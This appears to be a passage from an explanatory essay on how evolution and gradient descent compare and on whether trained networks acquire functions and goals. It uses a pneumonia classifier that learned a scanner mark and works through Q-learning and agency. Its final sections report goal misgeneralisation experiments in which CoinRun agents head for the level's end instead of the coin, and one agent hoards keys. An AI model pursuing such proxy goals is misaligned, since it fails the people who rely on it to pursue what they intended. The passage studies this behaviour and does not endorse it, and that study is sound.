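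The same mathematics covers reasoning from evidence. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2010) matches a version of the replicator equation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Suppose a detective thinks two suspects equally likely to be guilty, then finds a clue that is one and a half times as probable if the second did it. The probabilities become 40 and 60 per cent, just like the shares of the short-beaked and long-beaked birds, although the birds reach those shares by breeding, without comparing anything as the detective does. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) extends the match to continuous traits and to mutation, which corresponds to allowing for change in whatever is being tracked.

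### When does selection follow a gradient?

The replicator equation describes only how the shares of existing types change, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters of a single network and can give them values that no network has had before. To compare the two more closely, we need to add mutation to the replicator equation.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple kind of evolution. A program adds a small random number to every parameter of a network. It keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that shrinks the more the loss rises. The program never calculates the slope of the loss, but Whitelam and colleagues proved that as the random changes get smaller, its average path over many runs approaches gradient descent.

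The loss (x − 3)² shows why. At x = 1 the loss is 4. If a mutation is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1, adding 0.1 lowers the loss to 3.61, so the program keeps the change. Subtracting 0.1 raises the loss by 0.41, and with a moderate setting the program keeps such a change about 66 per cent of the time. On average x moves by 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.66 × 0.1, or about 0.017, while the formula for very small mutations predicts 0.02. With mutations of 0.01, the average is within 2 per cent of the prediction.

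If the program rejects every harmful mutation, the average direction is still downhill, but the average step no longer depends on the slope's steepness. In the example, the average step is 0.05 whether the slope is gentle or steep. Whitelam and colleagues also found good agreement in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. They note that more complicated schemes, such as those that combine networks or change their structure, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

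A program that keeps one network is very different from a population of animals, but Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gets a similar result for an asexual lineage. In each generation, the average genotype changes by the population's variance times the slope of the logarithm of fitness. If each generation meets different conditions, such as new predators, the slope varies too, much as it varies between batches in stochastic gradient descent. The expected change also follows the slope in Otwinowski and LaMont's model, where the population has only one type at a time and a helpful mutant takes over with a probability proportional to its advantage.

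Taken together, these results suggest that selection approximates gradient steps when:

- Traits vary continuously, and each mutation is so small that the fitness surface is nearly straight over that distance.
- Mutations are equally likely in all directions. If they are larger in some directions than in others, the population still tends to climb, but not by the steepest route.
- A variant's fitness doesn't depend on which other variants are present.
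- The population stays close together, either because it is tightly clustered or because each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises.
- Lineages don't exchange genes, or they do so in a way that preserves the other conditions.

Real populations often break these conditions. The sickle-cell variant, for example, differs from the usual gene by a single letter of DNA, with no intermediate mutation between them. The results are best read as showing that blind variation and selection *can* follow a slope without calculating it.

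### What the shared form leaves out

Software that trains a network calculates the slope for every parameter at once. Selection depends only on which variants did better, so it has to estimate the slope by trial. This difference matters more as the number of parameters grows. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length in the direction of the gradient, and the rest does not help or does harm. Selection may therefore follow the same path as gradient descent on average but need far more trials.

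The noise differs too. In Whitelam and colleagues' scheme, the random change to each parameter is independent of the others. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the choice of data, so a batch with an unusual number of dogs will push all the parameters that affect how the network recognizes dogs together. This difference in noise may affect which solution a network reaches, even if the average slope is the same.

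Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, has no counterpart in ordinary training. Two useful mutations that arose in different animals can come together in one descendant, but a training run has only one network at a time. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that mutations are an inefficient way to find improvements, because most of them go in bad directions. Recombination draws on variants that have already survived selection, so it can produce new combinations that vary in relatively harmless directions. In nature, though, genes often interact, and recombination can then break up a good combination.

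Populations can also split. Suppose birds with 1-centimetre and 3-centimetre beaks have plenty of seeds, while birds with medium beaks go hungry. The Price equation still correctly tracks the average of about 2 centimetres, a length hardly any bird has. If the two kinds stop interbreeding, they become separate species with separate averages. A training run doesn't split into two networks unless someone copies the file and trains each copy differently.

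The greatest difference may be that an animal's fitness often depends on the other animals around it. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three colours. Orange males take territory from blue ones, blue males guard their mates well against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak matings in the territories of orange ones. Each colour does well when the colour it beats is common, so their numbers rise and fall in a cycle. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't cycle if its steps are small enough, because each step lowers the loss and so it can't return to a point it has left. The difference doesn't hold for all evolution and all training, though. A network that learns a game by playing against copies of itself can also cycle, because its success depends on its opponents.

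Sometimes a quantity steadily falls even though average fitness doesn't steadily rise. Harper discusses populations near an evolutionarily stable state, a mixture to which selection returns the population after a small disturbance. As the population returns, a measure of its distance from that mixture always shrinks. One could call this measure the loss that selection lowers, but calculating it requires knowing where the population will end up, so it can't explain why the population goes there. An engineer's loss, by contrast, exists before training and helps cause each step.

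### Which process does training resemble?

Even a perfect mathematical match would leave open which biological process to compare with training. The mathematical results mostly compare gradient descent with natural selection, but *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the right comparison is with synaptic plasticity. Natural selection shaped the brain's general structure, its starting connections and the rules by which its synapses change. Engineers play the same role for an artificial network when they choose its structure, starting parameters and learning rule. Gradient descent is that learning rule, so it would correspond to the rules by which synapses change.

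Steven Byrnes replied that this is basically right, and that evolution mostly supplied an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. The size of the genome supports this view, because its roughly three billion letters are too few to specify separately each of the something like a hundred trillion synapses in an adult brain. Byrnes noted that psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby give learning a smaller role. If they are right, much of what a network acquires in training is the kind of thing people inherit. Another reply instead compared gradient descent to a swimming bacterium, which keeps going while the water gets richer in food and otherwise turns in a random direction.

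Training can be compared with evolution because most networks, unlike newborn animals, start from random parameters, so training may have to supply what an animal inherits as well as what it learns. Grimmer estimates that a line of people hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard about 730 billion words. This is closer to the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the language model GPT-3 than to what any one person hears, though newer models train on trillions. But the comparison is loose, because a child doesn't inherit what its parents learned from the words they heard. Selection could act on that experience only through who survived and had children, over some 4,000 generations, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters after every batch.

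A third possibility is that evolution is an outer loop that sets the starting point for an inner loop, learning. Learning can then affect evolution without offspring inheriting what their parents learned. Biologists call one version of this the Baldwin effect. Downing's *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect* describes it as a plausible but unproven theory that learning can speed up evolution, and says that simple computer models first showed it could work in the 1980s.

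Grimmer's model shows why selection might favour fast learners. Young birds must learn to recognise predators, and each mistake carries some risk of death. If that risk is 10 per cent, a bird that makes two mistakes before learning the skill has an 81 per cent chance of surviving, while one that makes six has a 53 per cent chance, even if both end up equally skilled. So fitness depends on the whole course of learning, not just the final result.

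In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested the nested arrangement on small networks. In each generation, every network trained briefly by gradient descent, and the program then selected those that performed best. Their offspring inherited the parents' parameters from *before* this training, with random changes. Selection could therefore favour networks that learned well, but no network inherited anything its parents had learned. For comparison, Midler and Vazquez also trained some networks by gradient descent alone and others by selection alone.

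One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform. Networks trained by either method alone kept it up for the maximum of 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, networks from the nested process kept it up for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. Yet Midler and Vazquez found that, in the same situations, the nested networks pushed the platform in the same direction as the successful ones more often than chance would explain.

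The other task was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations of the nested process, the networks' performance didn't improve. But when Midler and Vazquez gave them longer training by gradient descent, they mastered the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with an average of 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks first separate plants from animals and only later separate birds from fish, whereas the evolved networks separated all these groups at about the same time.

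Midler and Vazquez conclude that evolution can prepare a network to learn quickly without teaching it the task. The speed-up is large, but selection's role in it is less clear, and one of the journal's reviewers asked for a comparison without selection. On the second task, the starting parameters lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes of about 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, these changes alone would typically move a parameter by roughly 0.6. Larger starting parameters can make small networks learn faster and in less distinct stages, so some of the effect might have appeared even if the program had chosen the parents at random.

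Another reviewer noted that earlier researchers had already combined evolved starting points with learning, and that the results probably depend heavily on the settings. For example, each network had 100 passes of training per generation, but the most evolved networks needed 148. With about 50 more passes, they might not have seemed to fail. The editors of the journal, *eLife*, called the study useful but its evidence incomplete.

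Machine learning can also suggest hypotheses about how natural selection shaped circuits in cells and brains, as Frank (2025) argues in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*. One is that randomly connected networks may be more useful than people expect. The differences between the steps of machine learning and natural selection matter little for this purpose, as long as both face similar problems and tend to reach similar solutions.

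The best comparison therefore depends on what we want to explain. Gradient descent is more like plasticity in that each change builds directly on what the same system has already learned, but more like evolution in that it may have to build abilities that animals are born with. The nested picture fits the development of a series of networks, in which engineers try out structures and learning rules, keep those that train well and use them in the next network. Unlike natural selection, though, this process involves foresight, because engineers can predict some of the results of their choices.

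## Does training give a network or its parts functions?

On the selected-effects theory, natural selection gave the heart its function, and on Garson's and Shea's theories, learning can give functions too. Training resembles both processes in some ways, so it may give functions to the parts of a network. The hardest cases are networks that have learned something nobody wanted, because their parts then don't do what people want them to do.

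Suppose engineers train an image classifier to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays of 1,000 patients at one hospital. The hospital has two scanners. Staff take the portable one to patients too ill to leave their beds, and it prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Pneumonia appears in 450 of the 500 images with the mark, but in only 50 of the 500 from the other scanner. A classifier that relied only on the mark would be right 90 per cent of the time. After training, one unit in the network responds strongly to the mark, and its response raises the network's estimated probability of pneumonia. The engineers haven't noticed the mark and don't know about the unit.

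Then a second hospital starts using the classifier. Its scanners don't print a mark, so the unit never responds, and the network misses many cases of pneumonia. Whether the unit has failed depends on what it is for. The table gives two possible answers.

| X-ray | What the unit does | If it is for detecting the mark | If it is for indicating pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, pneumonia | Responds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
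| Mark, no pneumonia | Responds | Succeeds | False alarm |
| No mark, pneumonia | Stays silent | Succeeds | Misses a case |
| No mark, no pneumonia | Stays silent | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Even if the unit's function is to indicate pneumonia, "malfunction" may be the wrong word for what happens at the second hospital. The unit works just as it did before, like the mice's ears after the hawks became silent, but the conditions have changed. The unit would more clearly malfunction if an error in copying the file left it unable to respond to the mark at the first hospital.

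### What training favoured

On an etiological theory, the unit's function depends on why it influences the diagnosis. With the usual loss for this kind of task, the slope for the connection between the unit and the network's output is the unit's activity times the error, averaged over all the images. The error is the network's probability of pneumonia minus the right answer, which is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for the others.

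Suppose the network starts by giving every patient a probability of 0.5, and the unit's activity is 1 when the mark is present and 0 when it isn't. The average error for the marked images is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Half of the images are marked, and the others add nothing to the slope because the unit's activity is 0. The slope is therefore −0.2, and gradient descent strengthens the connection. If only half of the marked images had shown pneumonia, the slope would have been zero. The connection is strong because the mark and pneumonia tended to occur together in the training images.

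In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that histories like this can give a network's inner states functions. On their view, which follows the selected-effects theory, a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Training strengthened the unit's influence because its activity carried information about pneumonia. By this reasoning, the unit's function is to indicate pneumonia, and its inactivity at the second hospital misrepresents the patients who have it.

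But training also favoured the unit's response to the mark, which raises the same problem as the frog's detector. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument of Fodor's to networks. If dogs usually cause a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs or dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Appealing to function helps, but it doesn't fully settle the unit's case. Neander's rule would favour detecting the mark, the unit's most immediate contribution, while Millikan's would favour indicating pneumonia, since relying on the unit lowered the loss only when the patient had pneumonia.

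The right description may not match any human category. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that what a network represents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training differs so much from human experience. For example, the unit might respond to any small bright shape in that corner, if the mark was the only such shape in the training images.

### Can a model trained on text have functions that involve the world?

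Coelho Mollo and Millière focus mainly on language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Engineers then train it further, partly on people's preferences between its answers. The model learns only from text, so it isn't obvious how its inner states could have functions that concern anything else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about training on preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Whether an answer succeeds then depends on how the world is, not just on which words usually follow others. They conclude that states which helped the model give accurate answers acquired the function of carrying information about what those answers are about. The states can have this function even if the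 model is sometimes wrong, and a false answer can be a failure because they have it.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when the procedure isn't what makes the models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states are about anything is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Simple animals can have states that are about things, and a system can produce impressive results without having any such states. This seems right. The mark unit could also get its function from a short period of training that added little to what the rest of the network could do.

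Their argument about pre-training is more tentative. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network with limited room will often predict text better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. The clearest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's inner activity. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered the activity so that it represented one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was using this information.

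Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these patterns of activity have the function of carrying information about the board. They expect pre-training to have such results only in limited areas, because most text doesn't follow rules as strict as those of a game.

They also consider a version of Swampman in which an untrained network has, by chance, exactly the same parameters as a trained one. They say its states have no functions, although a little training would soon begin to provide some. If the chance network matched the pneumonia classifier, the two files would be identical, and no test of the files could show which one had a unit with a function. The copy at the second hospital differs from the chance network because it was copied from the trained network, so its parameters are a result of that training.

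### Can one network undergo selection?

All this assumes that gradient descent is a kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it is close enough, because training keeps parameter arrangements that lower the loss, much as selection keeps traits that raise fitness. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, while training adjusts parameters in a direction that reduces the loss. They don't think this affects whether training can give rise to functions.

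A more serious difference is that gradient descent changes a single network, so there are no rival versions to select among. This is a problem for Garson's theory, which requires something to outlast or outreproduce the alternatives in a population.

One reply is that the parts of a network compete even if whole networks don't. Suppose a unit begins to respond to shadows in the lungs of exactly the patients who have pneumonia. If the network still gave every patient a probability of 0.5, the slope for this unit's connection to the output would be −0.25. But if the network has already learned to use the mark, and gives a probability of 0.9 to patients with it and 0.1 to the rest, the slope is only −0.09. The mark unit has left less error to correct, so the connection from the better unit grows more slowly.

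Slower growth doesn't eliminate a connection, but many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If each step shrinks parameters by 1 per cent, a connection that gets no support from the data loses nearly two-thirds of its strength in 100 steps. Useful connections therefore outlast the others. Engineers may also train ten networks and keep the one that does best on test images. If those images come from the first hospital, this favours networks that rely on the mark.

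These details may satisfy Garson's definition, but it would be odd if the unit had a function only because the engineers had turned on weight decay. An abstract for ECAP12 (2026), a European congress of analytic philosophy, proposes a broader theory that avoids this result. On this theory, a function requires only a history of reinforcement, though competition and reproduction can make the function more specific and its standard stronger. Gradient descent seems to provide such a history. Shea's account, which counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, doesn't require competitors either.

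Another difference, which may matter more, is that gradient descent can strengthen a connection before it has any effect, whereas natural selection can't favour a trait until it has one. If the connection from the mark unit starts with a strength of exactly zero, the unit has no effect on the diagnosis. The slope is still −0.2, so gradient descent strengthens the connection because of what it *would* do. On most etiological theories, a thing has its function because of effects that really occurred, and at this first step there haven't been any.

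After the first step, however, the connection affects the diagnosis, and later steps would weaken it if it raised the loss. By the end of training, it has lasted through thousands of corrections that could have removed it. This process seems similar enough to learning from feedback to give the connection a function under an etiological theory, unless the theory requires the connection to have had rivals.

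### Does training favour only words and opinions?

Even if training gives a network or its parts functions, they may not be the functions that Coelho Mollo and Millière have in mind. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent only statistics about which words occur together, and that training on people's judgements then redirects them towards what people believe rather than the world.

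Pointing out that the model's task is to predict words isn't enough to support the claim about pre-training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". The objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Othello-GPT's task was to predict moves, and it came to do this partly by keeping track of the board.

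Othello-GPT doesn't refute the objection, however. The moves so far determine the state of the board, so anything that tracks the board also tracks a complicated pattern in the list of moves. Training on correct lists can't favour tracking the board over tracking the pattern. In ordinary text, tracking the facts can differ from tracking patterns in the text, because people write things that are false. If most texts that mention the Great Wall of China say it is visible from the Moon, pre-training favours states that help predict this claim, although it is false. The objection therefore looks strong for subjects on which writers are often wrong, and weaker where the text closely follows the facts.

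The same question arises about the X-rays. The "right answers" in the training data are labels that radiologists may have assigned by looking at the images. If the radiologists regularly mistook a certain kind of scar for pneumonia, training would strengthen units that respond to the scar. It is hard to say that training strengthened these units for indicating pneumonia, since they lowered the loss by matching the radiologists' opinions.

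But labels don't have to be opinions. The engineers could have used laboratory tests for infection, or records of how each patient's illness developed. Some language models are trained with rewards for writing computer programs that pass a test, whatever anyone thinks of the code. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that control robots, where training favours some inner states because they help the robot act successfully. So the objection applies only to some kinds of training.

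In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023; published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) grants that gradient descent is real selection but asks what sets the standard for that selection. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog's own dealings with the world set the standard. For a language model, the people who rate its answers set the standard. They know about fires and cats from experience, but the model receives only a score for its text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's history "borrows its world-connection from the raters".

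Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use words like "outside" and "heavy" differently, because going outside without protection is lethal and everything weighs much less. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

The pneumonia classifier does something similar when it applies patterns learned at one hospital to another, but so do animals. Turtle hatchlings crawl towards hotel lights because their responses evolved on dark beaches, and nobody concludes that those responses have no function. A system that adapts slowly may fail more often in a new place, but it can fail only if it has a function. Current language models are also more adaptable than the example suggests, since they can usually take account of being on Mars if someone tells them.

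The point about borrowing is better, though it proves less than Cojocariu wants. Suppose a handler rewards a dog for sitting down beside bags that contain drugs. The dog doesn't care about drugs, and the handler's knowledge sets the standard, but after training, the dog's sitting seems to have the function of indicating drugs. The dog can fail to meet the standard even though it is borrowed. Unlike a model that has only text, the dog can smell the drugs. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have learned about it from others. They have since acknowledged that language models differ substantially from living things because they depend on people for everything.

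The classifier has a more direct connection to the lungs than a text-only model does. Its labels may come from people, but its X-rays come from the patients' bodies, so its units can respond to the lungs themselves. The mark unit doesn't, but training on human labels didn't prevent it from doing so.

### Functions from what people intend

People make and use networks, so a network's parts might instead get their functions from human intentions, as the parts of a watch do. This account is hard to apply to the mark unit, because nobody put it in to do a certain job, the way a watchmaker puts in each wheel.

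Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that engineers' intentions can't give functions to parts of a network whose workings the engineers don't understand. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, the argument is that engineers can't intend a part to do something if they have no beliefs about how it works. On this view, the classifier as a whole has the function of detecting pneumonia, but nobody's intentions give the mark unit a function. Nothing the unit does at the second hospital can therefore count as failing to do what someone meant it to do.

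This seems right about the unit when training ends. But suppose an engineer later discovers it, and the first hospital starts using the unit's activity to sort old images by scanner. People now intend the unit to detect the mark, so it has the kind of function Hurshman denies to unknown parts, even though no parameter has changed.

The conference paper argues that people's intentions can give a part of a network a function even if those people never learn that the part exists. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them, even if training only taught it to predict text. Parts inherit functions from the system. If the system has the function of doing G, and a part contributes to G by doing F, the part has the function of doing F.

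The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers have found that certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates are part of the reason it does. The paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

The builders' intentions may not fully explain the function of the minerals in Roman concrete. If the builders kept this recipe because earlier harbour walls had lasted, the minerals were in later walls partly because of what they did in earlier ones. On an etiological theory, that history could also give them the function of forming plates. The first batch would be a better test, because it had no such history. If its minerals already had that function, the builders' intentions must have been enough to give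 it to them.

Under the theory, whether the mark unit has a function depends on the hospital. Doctors at the first hospital use the classifier to detect pneumonia, and the unit contributes by detecting the mark, so detecting the mark is its function. At the second hospital, which uses a copy of the same file, the unit contributes nothing, so it seems to have no function there and nothing to fail at.

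The paper's account is meant to allow for malfunction, which it defines as a part's failure to make its characteristic contribution. But this requires a way to decide which contribution is characteristic. If the first hospital sets the standard, the unit at the second malfunctions because of how the first uses another copy. If each hospital sets its own standard, a part that has never worked at a hospital can't malfunction there. The same question arises for any theory that bases malfunction on what similar parts usually do.

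Another difficulty is that whether the mark unit has a function may depend on how we describe what the users want. The doctors at the first hospital already know which patients were too ill to leave their beds. The unit has a function if they want correct diagnoses, but may have none if they want to learn something they can't tell from what they already know, because it contributes almost nothing to that even there.

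The best reason to accept deployment functions is that they suit the work of people who study networks. These researchers usually want to know whether a part helps with the task people now use the system for, and its training history may not matter to them. But that history sometimes does matter, as when engineers want to stop the next classifier from relying on the mark. They need to know why the unit developed, which means looking at the training images.

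### What taking a network apart can show

Cummins's theory requires only a good explanation of how the parts enable the network to do what it does, not a history or an intention. Interpretability researchers try to provide such explanations. They might begin by finding the images to which the mark unit responds most strongly, all of which would have the mark. But this is only a correlation, because the same images also come from the portable scanner and show patients lying in bed, and the unit might be responding to either of these instead.

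A researcher could separate these possibilities by pasting the mark onto X-rays of healthy patients taken on the other scanner. If the network's estimated probability of pneumonia rose from 10 to 60 per cent, then returned to 10 when the researcher held the unit's activity at zero, this would be strong evidence that the unit detects the mark and passes its effect on to the diagnosis.

Millière and Buckner make the same distinction for language models. Being able to read information from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", where the verb has to match "keys" and not the nearer word "cabinet". This shows that the model had been using the erased information.

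Experiments of this kind become more important as networks grow. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many similarities that other researchers had reported between models disappeared.

A correlation can also be real but misleading. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses map-like matches, such as patterns of activity that follow the order of historical events. A model's activity may match one thing only because that thing matches another, which better explains what the model does. Williams therefore counts a match as representation only if the model uses it in a way that explains its success. At the first hospital, the mark unit's activity matches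 pneumonia only because the mark does. The unit's success there depends both on its link to the mark and on the mark's link to pneumonia, so Williams's condition doesn't clearly settle whether the unit represents the mark or pneumonia.

Some units seem to have a fairly simple role. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found single units in the language model Llama-2 that reliably encode where a place is or when an event happened. Other jobs need groups of units, called circuits. Researchers have found circuits that match verbs to their subjects.

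Every theory of function can use such findings, because we have to pick out a part before we can ask what it is for. But the word "job" can be misleading. The findings describe what units and circuits do, so they directly support functions only in Cummins's sense. They don't show that a part is supposed to do its job, or that anyone would want it to. For example, the mark unit has one clear job, but the classifier would be more useful at the second hospital if training had produced a different unit.

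To find out whether the unit has a function in the etiological sense, the engineers would have to study its training. They could print the mark on a random half of the images, so that it no longer predicts pneumonia, and train the network again from the same starting parameters. If no unit then uses the mark to raise the probability of pneumonia, we can conclude that the original unit has its role because the mark predicted the disease in the original training images. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of the heart, so it may be easier to establish why a network has a certain part than why an animal does.

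## Does a trained system pursue the goal it was trained towards?

The pneumonia classifier may have the function of detecting pneumonia, but it doesn't pursue anything. It receives an X-ray and produces a number, and that number doesn't affect which X-ray comes next. Other trained systems look much more as if they had goals. A program that plays a video game may jump over a pit, wait for an enemy to pass and take another route if something blocks the first. But such a program isn't always pursuing what its training rewarded.

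The training criterion is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the score in a game. A function is what the system, or a part of it, is for as a result of training. A goal, here, is an outcome that the system reaches by adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change. All three can differ, as they do in a dog trained to sit beside bags containing drugs. The training criterion was sitting beside the right bags, and the function of the sitting is to indicate drugs. But the dog's goal is probably the treat it gets as a reward, and if the handler began to give treats for barking, the dog would soon bark.

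### Which trained systems are agents?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only some kinds of training produce agents, by which he means systems with goals. He starts from a theory of action by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and discovers that red pellets are good to eat. On Dretske's theory, its pecking at them becomes an action because it meets three conditions:

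- Some internal state of the bird is correlated with red pellets.
- The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but it didn't learn to do this, so it doesn't act.

Butlin objects that image classifiers meet all three of Dretske's conditions. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training on labelled images gave it a pattern of activity that correlates with pandas, and the pattern came to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. By those conditions, labelling a panda is therefore an action, and AlexNet is an agent. Butlin thinks this is wrong because AlexNet, like a heart, performs a function without pursuing any goal.

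Butlin attributes what AlexNet lacks to the way it learned. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the right answer for each input, and the system's outputs don't affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a numerical reward, and each output helps determine the next input. Moving left in a game, for example, changes what appears on the screen. A move that brings no reward now may make a large one possible later, so the system has to learn which situations are worth reaching.

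A method called Q-learning shows how a system can do this. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards removing this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key earns nothing, but opening a door with it earns 10. The estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. The first time the program opens the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The program now tends to pick up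 keys because they let it open doors, even though picking one up has never earned it a reward.

AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because the labels it outputs don't affect the images it receives later. Even if they did, its training wouldn't take that effect into account. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent is something that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through learning that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and that serves to increase reward over a whole series of steps.

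This makes agency depend on history. A game-playing program remains an agent after it stops learning. But if engineers use supervised learning to train a second program to copy every move of the first, Butlin says the copy is not an agent, even though it plays identically. Like Swampman's heart, the copy lacks the right past. This is awkward for anyone who wants to predict what the copy will do, since it will go round a blocked route just as the original does.

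Butlin is more interested in norms, and on his account, having a goal means that a system's actions succeed or fail by how much they contribute to reward. He doesn't mean this to describe having a goal in mind, or acting for a goal rather than from habit. If a program reliably heads for something that no longer earns a reward, his account seems to imply that it is failing at its goal, though it may be succeeding at a different one in the sense of "goal" used here.

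### Does a language model pass the test?

During pre-training, a language model's predictions don't change the text it sees next, so Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. When people use the model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model has not learned to take advantage of this.

Most current models also go through reinforcement learning. In the simplest kind, the model writes an answer and receives a score for it. Whether this meets Butlin's condition depends on what we count as an output. If the output is the whole answer, it has no effect on the next question. The model is then like a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin says such programs are not generally agents. If each token is an output, each output affects the next input and gets some of the credit for the final score, so the model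 can learn to begin an answer in a way that makes a good ending more likely. The second description seems better, because the model produces its answers one token at a time.

Longer tasks make the case clearer. A model may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and be rewarded only if the program finally works. Its outputs affect its later inputs, and the training favours outputs that lead to success several steps later. On Butlin's account, such a model is an agent. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further for systems that use a model of their environment to search the possible consequences of their actions, and says they are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons.

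A language model's immediate goal usually comes from its instructions, which might be to find a train timetable or write a poem. If training favoured following instructions, the model can take on a goal that never came up in training, much as Millikan's chameleon can turn a new colour. We therefore couldn't tell from the training criterion alone what the model is pursuing at a given moment.

### The coin at the end of the level

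The best-known experiment in which a system's goal differed from its criterion used a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started at the left of each level to get past enemies and obstacles and reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

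The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but it pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up quite often, because the coin is often in the way. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than that it was pursuing the coin.

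Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent, which had been rewarded for reaching the coin, was heading for the end wall or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent moved right through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall.

The agent arguably did learn to pursue what training rewarded. The programmers' formula mentioned a coin, but on the training levels, a formula that rewarded reaching the end would have given the same results. As with the frog's detector, the history fitted both descriptions equally well, and the agent presumably learned whichever was easier. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent ignored the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins placed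 anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them in the rest of the level too. This remedy is simple, but engineers first have to notice which two things have been going together in training.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to overvalue a means to its reward. It was rewarded for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

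### Goals left over from earlier training

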